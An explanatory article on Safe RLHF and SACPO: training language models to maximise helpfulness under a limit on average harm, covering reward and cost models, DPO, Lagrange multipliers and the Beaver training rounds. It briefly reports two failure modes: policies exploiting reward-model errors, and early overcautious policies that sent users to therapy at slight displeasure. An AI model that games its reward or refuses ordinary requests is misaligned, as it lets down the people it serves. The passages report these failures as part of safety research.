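# Safe RLHF and SACPO: training language models under a limit on average harm

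## What does it mean to train a language model under a safety limit?

Safe RLHF and SACPO are methods for training a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harmfulness of its responses below a chosen limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, combined two older techniques: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, and safe reinforcement learning, in which a controller maximises one quantity while keeping another within bounds. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at the Japanese internet company LY Corporation, then proposed SACPO as a simpler and more stable way to reach the same goal. Both groups worked with Alpaca-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters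 (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and is small compared with commercial assistants.

### From comparisons to a reward

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt is called a *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Training shifts probability from some responses to others. The *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model before the training step in question.

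RLHF usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this step in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper on the InstructGPT models. Labellers then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking can be split into pairs, and a preference dataset is a list of such pairs, each with a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). Comparisons are appealing partly because they are often easier to collect than expert answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

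Turning comparisons into a score takes an assumption about how people choose. Most of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

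When the two scores are equal, the labeller picks each response half the time. The labeller picks the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and 88% of the time when it is 2. A *reward model* is a neural network that estimates this hidden score. Developers often build it by giving the fine-tuned language model a final layer that outputs a single number, then train it to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$ over the preference dataset. This loss is large when the network scores the rejected response well above the preferred one.

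The reward can only be as good as the comparisons behind it. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the score is a noisy summary of what most labellers prefer. The score also has no natural zero, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt would leave all the predicted choices unchanged. This doesn't matter for ranking responses, but it does for a safety limit, since "cost no higher than zero" is meaningless until zero is defined. Safe RLHF defines it using separate labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe.

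### The RLHF objective and its KL penalty

Training on the reward alone tends to go wrong, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with both. The two scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that they diverged, with the reward model used in training giving higher scores, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit that model's errors.

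The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the policy's responses to them. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the trained policy concentrates on responses that were improbable under the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the KL penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in the responses, which could otherwise collapse to a few high-scoring answers.

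$\beta$ is chosen by trial and error. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and suspected that they could have dropped the penalty. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports using 0.05, but getting better results with 0.0325 when the reward model was large (70 billion parameters). This fits the idea that a smaller penalty is enough to prevent over-training when the reward model is better. Values from different projects can't be compared directly, because $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward, and each reward model has its own scale.

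The usual algorithm for maximising this objective is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between sampling from the current policy and taking several gradient steps that make better-than-expected choices more probable. To keep one batch of samples from changing the policy too much, it stops rewarding updates that push the ratio of a choice's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band, for example 0.8 to 1.2.

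### The exact solution, and DPO

PPO searches for the best policy by trial, but the objective also has an exact solution, on which both DPO and SACPO rest:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\;\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, then divides the results by their total $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and 7.4 when $\beta = 0.5$. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, however high its reward.

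For any prompt $x$, the RLHF objective can be rearranged into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

Knowing the formula does not yet give anyone a trained model. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and there are far too many to add up. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around it by solving the formula for the reward:

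$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels, and the loss for training a reward model becomes a loss for training the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

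Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises this loss by ordinary gradient descent on the preference dataset. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. Without this weighting, training could make the model's text degenerate.

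Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of generated text, and matched or improved on earlier methods in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. It is equivalent to RLHF only if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the dataset is rich enough to determine the reward. With limited data, DPO and PPO are not guaranteed to reach the same policy.

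### Why one score is awkward

So far we have assumed that a single number can measure the quality of a response. Dai and colleagues illustrate the problem with this using a prompt that asks how to become a serial killer. One response gives a complete, well-organised answer, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The first answers the question more helpfully, but the second is less harmful. A labeller who must pick the "better" response has to decide implicitly how much harm to accept for a given amount of helpfulness.

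Ouyang and colleagues faced the same conflict. Their labellers put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because those were what the researchers really cared about. The reward model was therefore trained on different priorities from those used in the evaluations, and the researchers left this mismatch as a design problem for later work.

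Bai and colleagues collected judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness separately. In some conversations, crowdworkers asked for help and picked the more helpful response at each turn. In others, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response. A reward model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other, so the two scores often conflict. When training combined them, many early policies were overcautious and advised users to seek therapy or professional help whenever they expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers' explanation is that a flat refusal is easy to learn and scores close to the maximum for harmlessness, while helpfulness takes much more skill. They partly fixed this by raising the share of helpfulness prompts.

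The same experiments also show that a single score can work. A reward model trained on a mixture of both datasets learned to favour help where it was appropriate and polite refusal where it was not, and larger reward models were much less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. The remaining objection is that developers lack control over the trade-off between helpfulness and harm. It depends on the labelling instructions and the mix of data, so a developer can neither see exactly what it is nor set it in advance.

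### A limit on expected cost

With two scores the developer can state the trade-off openly. Let the *reward* $r$ measure how helpful a response is and the *cost* $c$ how harmful it is, with positive cost for harmful responses and negative cost for harmless ones. The training problem, in the form that Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, give it, is then

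$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le b$$

where $b$ is the threshold. The requirement on the right is the *expected-cost constraint*: averaged over prompts and over the policy's responses to them, the cost may not exceed $b$. Wachi and colleagues write the same problem with a safety score in place of a cost. Their score is high for safe responses, so its average must stay at or above a threshold, and a change of sign turns one version into the other.

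Dai and colleagues first required the cost of every response to every prompt to be zero or less. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that all possible responses are safe, so Safe RLHF limits the average cost instead. They call this limit a surrogate for the original requirement, and they do not argue that average harm is the quantity that matters most.

Training a language model under a safety limit was tractable because engineers had studied such problems for decades as constrained Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, a controller repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state with some probability. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with its own threshold. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total costs stay within the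 thresholds. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999), the standard book on the subject, covers systems in which a single controller pursues several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput.

Text generation fits this scheme fairly naturally. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* treats a whole response as one episode, each token as an action, and the prompt together with the text so far as the state. In the alignment problem, there is one reward and one cost, both for the finished response, so Wachi and colleagues describe their setting as a special case of the constrained process.

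The practice of averaging comes from the borrowed framework. It makes sense for a queue, where a fast packet offsets a slow one for most purposes. It is much less obvious that a harmless answer to one person offsets a harmful answer to someone else.

### The multiplier, in an example with two responses

A constraint is hard to train against directly, because a gradient step needs a quantity to push up or down. The Lagrangian method, which Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, investigated for processes with expected total costs, replaces the constraint with a price. The *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda \ge 0$ is the charge per unit of cost above the threshold:

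$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] - b\big)$$

For any fixed $\lambda$ this is ordinary RLHF with the combined score $r - \lambda c$ in the place of the reward. The exact solution from before therefore carries over, as Liu and colleagues show:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\;\exp\big([r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)]/\beta\big)}{Z_\lambda(x)}$$

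The remaining step is to choose $\lambda$, the weight on harm. Liu and colleagues derive a simple rule for adjusting it. They compute the average harm of the best policy for the current $\lambda$, then raise $\lambda$ if that average is above the threshold and lower it, though never below zero, if the average is below. Under mild conditions, the best policy for the value where $\lambda$ settles solves the original constrained problem.

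Suppose there is only one prompt, with two possible responses. Response A is helpful but harmful, with reward 3 and cost +2. Response B is less helpful but harmless, with reward 1 and cost −2. The reference policy gives each response half the time, $\beta$ is 1, and the threshold is 0.

The combined score of A is $3 - 2\lambda$ and that of B is $1 + 2\lambda$. Since the reference probabilities are equal, they drop out, and the solution gives A with probability $\sigma\big((3 - 2\lambda) - (1 + 2\lambda)\big) = \sigma(2 - 4\lambda)$. Different prices lead to different policies:

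| Price $\lambda$ | Share of response A | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 2.76 | +1.52 |
| 0.25 | 73% | 2.46 | +0.92 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 12% | 1.24 | −1.52 |

When $\lambda = 0$, the policy ignores cost, gives the harmful response 88% of the time, and exceeds the limit by a wide margin. At $\lambda = 0.5$, both responses have a combined score of 2, so the policy gives each one half the time. The mean cost is then $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 0$, exactly at the threshold.

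We can check the answer without a multiplier. If $p$ is the share of A, the mean cost is $4p - 2$, so the limit allows every $p$ up to 0.5. The reward minus the KL penalty rises with $p$ until $p$ reaches 0.88, so the best permitted choice is $p = 0.5$. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the rate at which this penalised reward rises as the limit is relaxed. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.04 lets $p$ rise from 0.5 to 0.51, which increases the penalised reward by about 0.02. That is a rate of 0.5 per unit of permitted cost, which matches $\lambda = 0.5$.

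The table shows the advantage of setting a limit over choosing a fixed weight for a weighted sum of the two scores. A weight of 0.25 would have missed the threshold, and a weight of 1 would have reduced helpfulness more than the limit required. A developer could not have known this beforehand, because the right weight depends on how the scores are scaled and how the model responds to training. Training under the limit finds the right weight, 0.5 in this case, and gives the same policy as a weighted sum with that weight.

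Half of this policy's responses are still harmful. The policy meets the limit because the −2 of each harmless response cancels the +2 of each harmful one. A policy that always gave some third response with a cost of exactly 0 would have the same mean cost, so it would satisfy the constraint equally well. This kind of criterion is called *risk-neutral* because it depends only on a policy's average outcome, regardless of the spread around it. Bai and colleagues raised the possibility of a different criterion early on. In a footnote, they see no good reason to use the raw score as the training reward, and expect that punishing bad behaviour more heavily might improve the worst outputs.

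The spread is large in real models too. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model under a limit of 0 and scored five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts with a learned cost model. The policy they judged best had a mean cost of −0.58, just below the limit, with a spread of ±16.70. They attribute such spreads partly to the wide range of possible scores and partly to an objective that puts less weight on variance than on expected cost.

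## How does Safe RLHF turn human judgements into a cost score?

Safe RLHF gets the cost of a response from a *cost model*, a neural network that Dai and colleagues trained on the judgements of 70 paid annotators. The method therefore limits the average of whatever this network learned to measure.

### Labels and rankings

Safe RLHF uses an annotation method that Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed in *BeaverTails*, a dataset paper from the same Peking University group. They took questions people had written to provoke harmful answers from a model, sampled several responses to each from Alpaca-7B, and had annotators judge the responses in two stages.

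In the first stage, an annotator reads one prompt and one response and checks the pair against 14 categories of harm. These are hate speech, discrimination, violence, financial and property crime, privacy violation, drugs and weapons, non-violent unethical behaviour, sexual content, controversial topics and politics, terrorism and organised crime, self-harm, animal abuse, child abuse, and misinformation about ethics, law or safety. The annotator labels the pair "safe" only if it poses no risk in any category. A pair with a harmful question therefore counts as safe if the response refuses it or talks the user out of it.

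In the second stage, annotators see several responses to the same prompt, with their labels attached, and rank them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When ranking helpfulness, they ignore law and morality. If someone asks for a crime plan, for example, the more detailed and workable plan ranks higher. When ranking harmlessness, they must place every safe response above every unsafe one. Under the guidelines, a safe response that offers advice, facts or legal grounds is preferred to a bare refusal. Dai and colleagues collected three to six responses per prompt, which gives 3 to 15 pairs to compare.

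The project began with a single annotation stage, during which researchers and annotators disagreed about whether a response has to be correct to be harmless, and about how an assistant should handle subjects like gun control. For two weeks the researchers rejected every batch. Breaking the safety question into 14 yes-or-no questions raised agreement in the quality checks by about 15%, and the annotators' agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months.

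The researchers also chose annotators who largely agreed with them. Of about 200 candidates, 70 passed a test that required them to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers. The researchers then sampled at least a tenth of each batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of the sample. The data therefore reflect one team's standard of harm, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' similar cultural backgrounds may have narrowed that standard further.

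Even so, the annotators often disagreed. Dai and colleagues report agreement of 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on harmlessness, compared with the 50% expected if two people chose between two responses at random. Agreement was lower, at 61.65%, when annotators gave a single overall ranking, which Dai and colleagues take as evidence for separating the two qualities.

The larger BeaverTails release makes that evidence look weaker. It contains 333,963 annotations, averaging 3.34 annotators per question-answer pair, and agreement was only 62.39% for helpfulness rankings and 60.91% for harmlessness rankings. These separate rankings were about as unreliable as the single ranking in Safe RLHF, although the two projects used different responses. Annotators agreed much more often (81.68%) on the safe/unsafe label, which also determines where zero lies on the cost scale.

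### The cost-model loss

The cost model has the same design as a reward model. It starts as LLaMA-7B, the model underlying Alpaca-7B, and outputs a score $C(x,y)$. In each pair, let $y_w$ be the response that the annotator ranked as *more* harmful and $y_l$ the other one, so the "winner" here is the worse response. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a response with the label "unsafe" and $-1$ for one with the label "safe". The full training loss is

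$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(x,y_w)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(x,y_l)\big)\big] \;+\; \mu\,\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)^2\big]$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss used for reward models, applied to harm. It is small when the more harmful response has the higher cost. Like any loss based only on comparisons, it doesn't determine where zero falls on the cost scale.

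The middle term uses the labels to set where zero falls on the cost scale. An unsafe response adds only 0.05 to the loss if its cost is 3, but 1.31 if its cost is −1. Training therefore moves the costs of unsafe responses above zero and the costs of safe ones below it.

Dai and colleagues derive this term from the same model of choice as the rankings. They imagine a virtual response $y_0$ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. Labelling a real response unsafe then amounts to ranking it as more harmful than $y_0$, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of that judgement:

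$$p(y \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(C(x,y) - C(x,y_0)\big) = \sigma\big(C(x,y)\big)$$

Nobody has to write the boundary response, because each safety label already supplies the result of the comparison with it.

The last term penalises large positive or negative scores, to stabilise training and help the model generalise. Its weight $\mu$ was 0 in the first of Safe RLHF's three training rounds and 0.01 in the other two.

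### How accurate is the cost model?

Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each round, on responses from the latest policy. They also trained a "unified" model on balanced data from all three rounds, which they used for evaluation. On test data, the models matched the annotators this often:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful response of a pair | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
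| Safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

Disagreement among annotators leaves little room to improve the ranking accuracy, even though it looks low. If two annotators agree on 66.53% of pairs and judge independently, even a model that always predicted the more popular choice would match a single annotator at most 79% of the time.

The fall in the second row is more worrying. After the first round, the cost model put about 15% of responses on the wrong side of zero, probably because the data became harder. From the second round on, researchers added prompts that had drawn harmful responses from the previous model, and the responses being scored came from a policy that had already learned to avoid the most obvious harms. The cost model was therefore least reliable on the kinds of harm that remained.

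Harm also seems to take more data to learn than helpfulness. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that take images as well as text. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model reached 82.2% accuracy, while the cost model reached 54.5%, barely better than chance. The cost model reached 79.3% with 15,000 comparisons and then levelled off, with 80.4% at 30,000.

Since the labels alone can separate safe from unsafe, one might ask whether the rankings are needed. Dai and colleagues tested this by using the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, and harmlessness improved much less. The BeaverTails paper gives figures for a similar test, in which Ji and colleagues replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one per harm category. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's responses with those of the original Alpaca-7B:

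| Source of the cost | Wins on harmlessness | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost model with rankings and labels | 82.57% | 85.57% |
| Highest of the 14 probabilities | 64.50% | 74.00% |
| Average of the 14 probabilities | 59.07% | 69.43% |

Ji and colleagues suggest that averaging did worst because the number of categories a response falls into is a poor measure of how harmful it is. A response in three categories may be less dangerous than a response in one. A probability also can't exceed 1, so a classifier that scores two bad responses near 1 gives the policy little incentive to prefer the less bad one, whereas rankings preserve the difference between them.

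Dropping the labels instead would remove the cost score's zero point, and Dai and colleagues note that the method then degrades to a weighted sum with a fixed weight.

### Certainty of harm and severity of harm

A cost of 5 does not necessarily mean a worse harm than a cost of 2. This is an inference from the loss formula that Dai and colleagues do not draw themselves.

Suppose a share $p$ of annotators would label a certain response unsafe. Its average contribution to the label term is $-p \log \sigma(C) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-C)$. The slope of this expression with respect to $C$ is $\sigma(C) - p$, so it is lowest where $\sigma(C) = p$, that is, where

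$$C = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side is the *log-odds* of being judged harmful. A cost of 0 means annotators would split evenly, a cost of 2 means 88% would call the response unsafe, and a cost of 5 means 99.3% would. In the first BeaverTails release, each question-answer pair had only one annotator, so the network had to estimate these shares from the labels on similar pairs.

This calculation doesn't include the size of the harm. The annotation guidelines label a dismissive remark about a politician's supporters "unsafe", and a workable bomb recipe gets the same label, so both enter the loss as $s = +1$.

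The costs can even rank a mild harm above a serious one. If all annotators would call the dismissive remark unsafe, but only seven in eight would say so of a vaguely worded answer about spreading a disease, the label term puts the answer about disease at $\log 7$, or about 1.9. The term sets no upper limit on the remark's cost, which keeps rising, ever more slowly, for as long as training continues.

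The rankings add some information about severity. Suppose 88% of annotators call each of two responses to a prompt unsafe, and 90% rank A as the more harmful. The labels alone would give both a cost of 2. If we add the ranking term but leave out the squared penalty, A's cost rises to about 3.0 and B's falls to about 1.4. If annotators ranked A as more harmful because it could injure more people, its cost reflects that.

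But the scores reflect severity only partly. The gap between A and B depends on how many annotators consider A worse, not on how much worse they consider it. Many rankings also carry no information about severity. When one response is safe and the other unsafe, the rules determine the order, and when both are safe, the ranking mostly reflects how well each response refuses or advises.

Rankings also compare only responses to the same prompt. If we add 3 to the cost of every response to a question about shoplifting and leave the costs for a question about nerve gas unchanged, the ranking term stays the same. Only the labels and the squared penalty put the two questions on a common scale, and neither distinguishes a small harm from a large one. Training therefore only weakly constrains how the costs reflect severity across prompts. Some constraint remains because one network scores every response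 and may apply what it learned from one prompt to another. For example, it may learn from many comparisons that practical instructions rank as worse than vague ones.

The squared penalty further compresses the high end of the cost scale. With $\mu = 0.01$, the label and penalty terms together give a response that every annotator calls unsafe a cost of about 3.4. Rankings can shift that score, but because the penalty grows with the square of the score, placing a catastrophic response far above an ordinary harmful one adds heavily to the training loss.

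In practice, learned costs can be much larger than this. Liu and colleagues measured a spread of ±16.70. Read as log-odds, a cost of 16 means odds of about nine million to one. No set of human labels could justify that much certainty, so very high scores are a poor guide to probability as well as to severity.

### Did later severity labels change the score?

The same group later released the missing information in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 265,000 question-answer pairs labelled with 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. Minor harm is lawful, and people can deal with it themselves. Moderate harm can injure or kill individuals and requires help from the authorities or professionals. Severe harm affects whole groups, may cause mass casualties, and takes national or international resources to repair.

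A model can learn these levels to some extent. A moderation model that Ji and colleagues trained to filter a system's inputs and outputs assigned the correct severity level 85% of the time. It did less well on severe harm, identifying 64% of the severe cases, and 71% of the cases it labelled severe were correct.

However, neither *PKU-SafeRLHF* nor *Safe RLHF-V* trained a cost model directly on severity labels. The printed formula for the cost-model loss in *PKU-SafeRLHF* uses only the safe/unsafe labels and has no ranking term, although the text mentions a pairwise ranking loss. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji and colleagues graded harm as minor, moderate or severe and used these grades to train a filter. Their cost model learned from rankings and binary labels, with an adjustable weight between the two.

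*PKU-SafeRLHF* also contains the best evidence against the inference above. Ji and colleagues asked people to grade the safety of question-answer pairs and compared the grades with the cost scores. On average, cost rose as the grade got worse, and a cost of zero fell between the lowest safe grade and the highest unsafe one. The cost scores would be unlikely to follow human grades this well if they contained no information about severity.

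However, a score that measures only certainty would also rise with severity on average, because the worst harms are often the most obvious. Telling whether the score measures severity or only certainty would require cases such as trivial harms that everyone recognises and grave harms that are easy to miss. An average over all pairs can hide such cases, particularly if they are rare.

Cases of the second kind seem to occur in the data. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a method for adapting safety judgements to new policies, describes a relabelling of PKU-SafeRLHF examples under a different set of rules. Most of the changed labels were on borderline responses, which gave relevant facts in a neutral tone but could still help someone cause harm. If annotators split evenly over such a response, the label term gives it a cost near zero, however much damage the facts could do.

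## How does Safe RLHF train against the cost score, and what did it achieve?

Before settling for a limit on average cost, Dai and colleagues wrote the safety requirement for each response separately:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad c(x,y) \le 0 \;\;\text{for all prompts } x \text{ and responses } y$$

Under this form of the requirement, harmless answers can't make up for a harmful one, but it is hard to train against for two reasons. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that a language model gives every token some probability above zero. Taken literally, the requirement therefore fails if any harmful response exists, however unlikely. Training also uses only a sample of responses, and a harmless sample doesn't rule out harmful responses outside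 it.

Safe RLHF therefore limits the average instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

An average avoids both difficulties because a batch of responses is enough to estimate it and very improbable responses barely affect it. The constant $d$ sets a safety margin by requiring the mean cost to be $-d$ or lower.

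Dai and colleagues introduced $d$ to control the probability of harmful responses, but it does so only indirectly, because two policies can have the same mean cost and very different shares of harmful responses.

### One training step

Safe RLHF uses PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ on the cost. Each step updates the policy with $\lambda$ fixed, then updates $\lambda$.

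The policy first answers a batch of prompts. Dai and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens somewhat more likely than usual. The reward model and the cost model then each give each finished response a single score.

PPO adjusts the probability of each token in a response, but one score for the whole response doesn't show which tokens should become more or less probable. PPO therefore also trains critic networks to predict the final score from the text so far. A token's *advantage* estimates how much higher the outcome was than the critic's prediction at that point. Safe RLHF estimates one advantage for reward and another for cost, so the same token can count as both helpful and harmful.

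The KL penalty applies at every token. Safe RLHF subtracts half of it from the reward and adds the other half to the cost:

$$\hat r_t = r_t - \frac{\beta}{2}\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad \hat c_t = c_t + \frac{\beta}{2}\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are zero until the last token, where they equal the two scores. Training then combines the reward and cost parts with weight $\lambda$ on the cost and divides by $1 + \lambda$. Leaving aside PPO's clipping, the policy is maximising

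$$\frac{\hat r_t - \lambda \hat c_t}{1+\lambda} \;=\; \frac{r_t - \lambda c_t}{1+\lambda} \;-\; \frac{\beta}{2}\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

The division turns the two scores into a weighted average. At $\lambda = 1$ they count equally, and at $\lambda = 3$ the cost has three quarters of the weight. Without the division, raising $\lambda$ would also enlarge the whole training signal. Because the KL penalty is split evenly between the two scores, $\lambda$ cancels out of the last term, whose coefficient stays at $\beta/2$, or 0.05 in Safe RLHF.

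This differs slightly from the standard Lagrangian, where $\beta$ is constant relative to the reward. Multiplying the expression above by $1 + \lambda$ gives a KL penalty of $\beta(1+\lambda)/2$ per unit of reward. This penalty equals $\beta$ at $\lambda = 1$ and increases with $\lambda$, so putting more weight on reducing cost also keeps the policy closer to the reference policy.

Each policy update also includes a loss on the Alpaca instruction data. Ji and colleagues use the same kind of term to preserve the model's existing knowledge when they extend the method to images.

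### How λ moves

After the policy update, Safe RLHF adjusts the multiplier. It estimates $J_C$ from a moving average of recent cost scores and applies the rule

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\, J_C$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. The sign of $J_C$ decides whether $\lambda$ rises or falls. The extra factor $\lambda$ on the right appears because the rule takes a gradient step in $\ln\lambda$, and the slope of the penalty $\lambda J_C$ with respect to $\ln \lambda$ is $\lambda J_C$. Using the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ above zero automatically.

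With the settings of the later training rounds, $\alpha = 0.04$ and a threshold of −3, a single update has these effects:

| λ before | Mean cost | $J_C$ | λ after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +2 | 1.083 | +8.3% |
| 1 | −5 | −2 | 0.923 | −7.7% |
| 0.1 | −1 | +2 | 0.1008 | +0.8% |
| 5 | −1 | +2 | 7.46 | +49% |

The first and third rows violate the limit by the same amount, but the percentage change in $\lambda$ is about ten times smaller when $\lambda$ starts at 0.1. A multiplier that has shrunk during a long safe period therefore recovers slowly. If the mean cost stayed at −1, $\lambda$ would take about 114 updates to climb from 0.1 back to 1.

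The more common rule has no such lag. In standard PPO-Lagrangian, as *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes it, $\lambda$ changes according to the gap between mean cost and budget and cannot fall below zero. A plain version with the same step size would add 0.08 per update, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 in 12 updates.

Under the same constant violation, Safe RLHF's rule would raise $\lambda$ faster as $\lambda$ grows, from 1 to about 4 in ten updates and past 60 after fourteen. Dividing by $1 + \lambda$ limits the effect, since going from 4 to 60 raises the weight on cost only from 80% to 98%. These figures come from applying the printed rule to a constant mean cost. In a real run, the policy would respond to the higher weight on cost, and the cost would normally fall.

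That response also makes training less stable. $\lambda$ keeps rising while the mean cost is above the threshold, so it is often too high by the time the cost falls to the threshold. The policy then becomes too cautious, $\lambda$ falls, and the cycle can repeat. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple two-player game in which simultaneous gradient steps spiral away from the solution. The average over all the steps can still be close to the solution, but developers deploy the final model, not an average of its earlier versions. To damp the swings, Li and colleagues propose a variant that predicts the next gradient before each update.

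### Three rounds, from Alpaca to Beaver-v3

Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times, starting from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B and producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. They chose Alpaca partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts, which made useful comparisons possible. Each round used new responses, human labels and scoring models. The model from one round became the reference policy for the next. The KL penalty therefore limited how far the policy moved within each round, but not across all three.

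Several settings changed between rounds:

| | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 | Beaver-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on mean cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight on Alpaca data | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| New red-team prompts | no | yes | yes |

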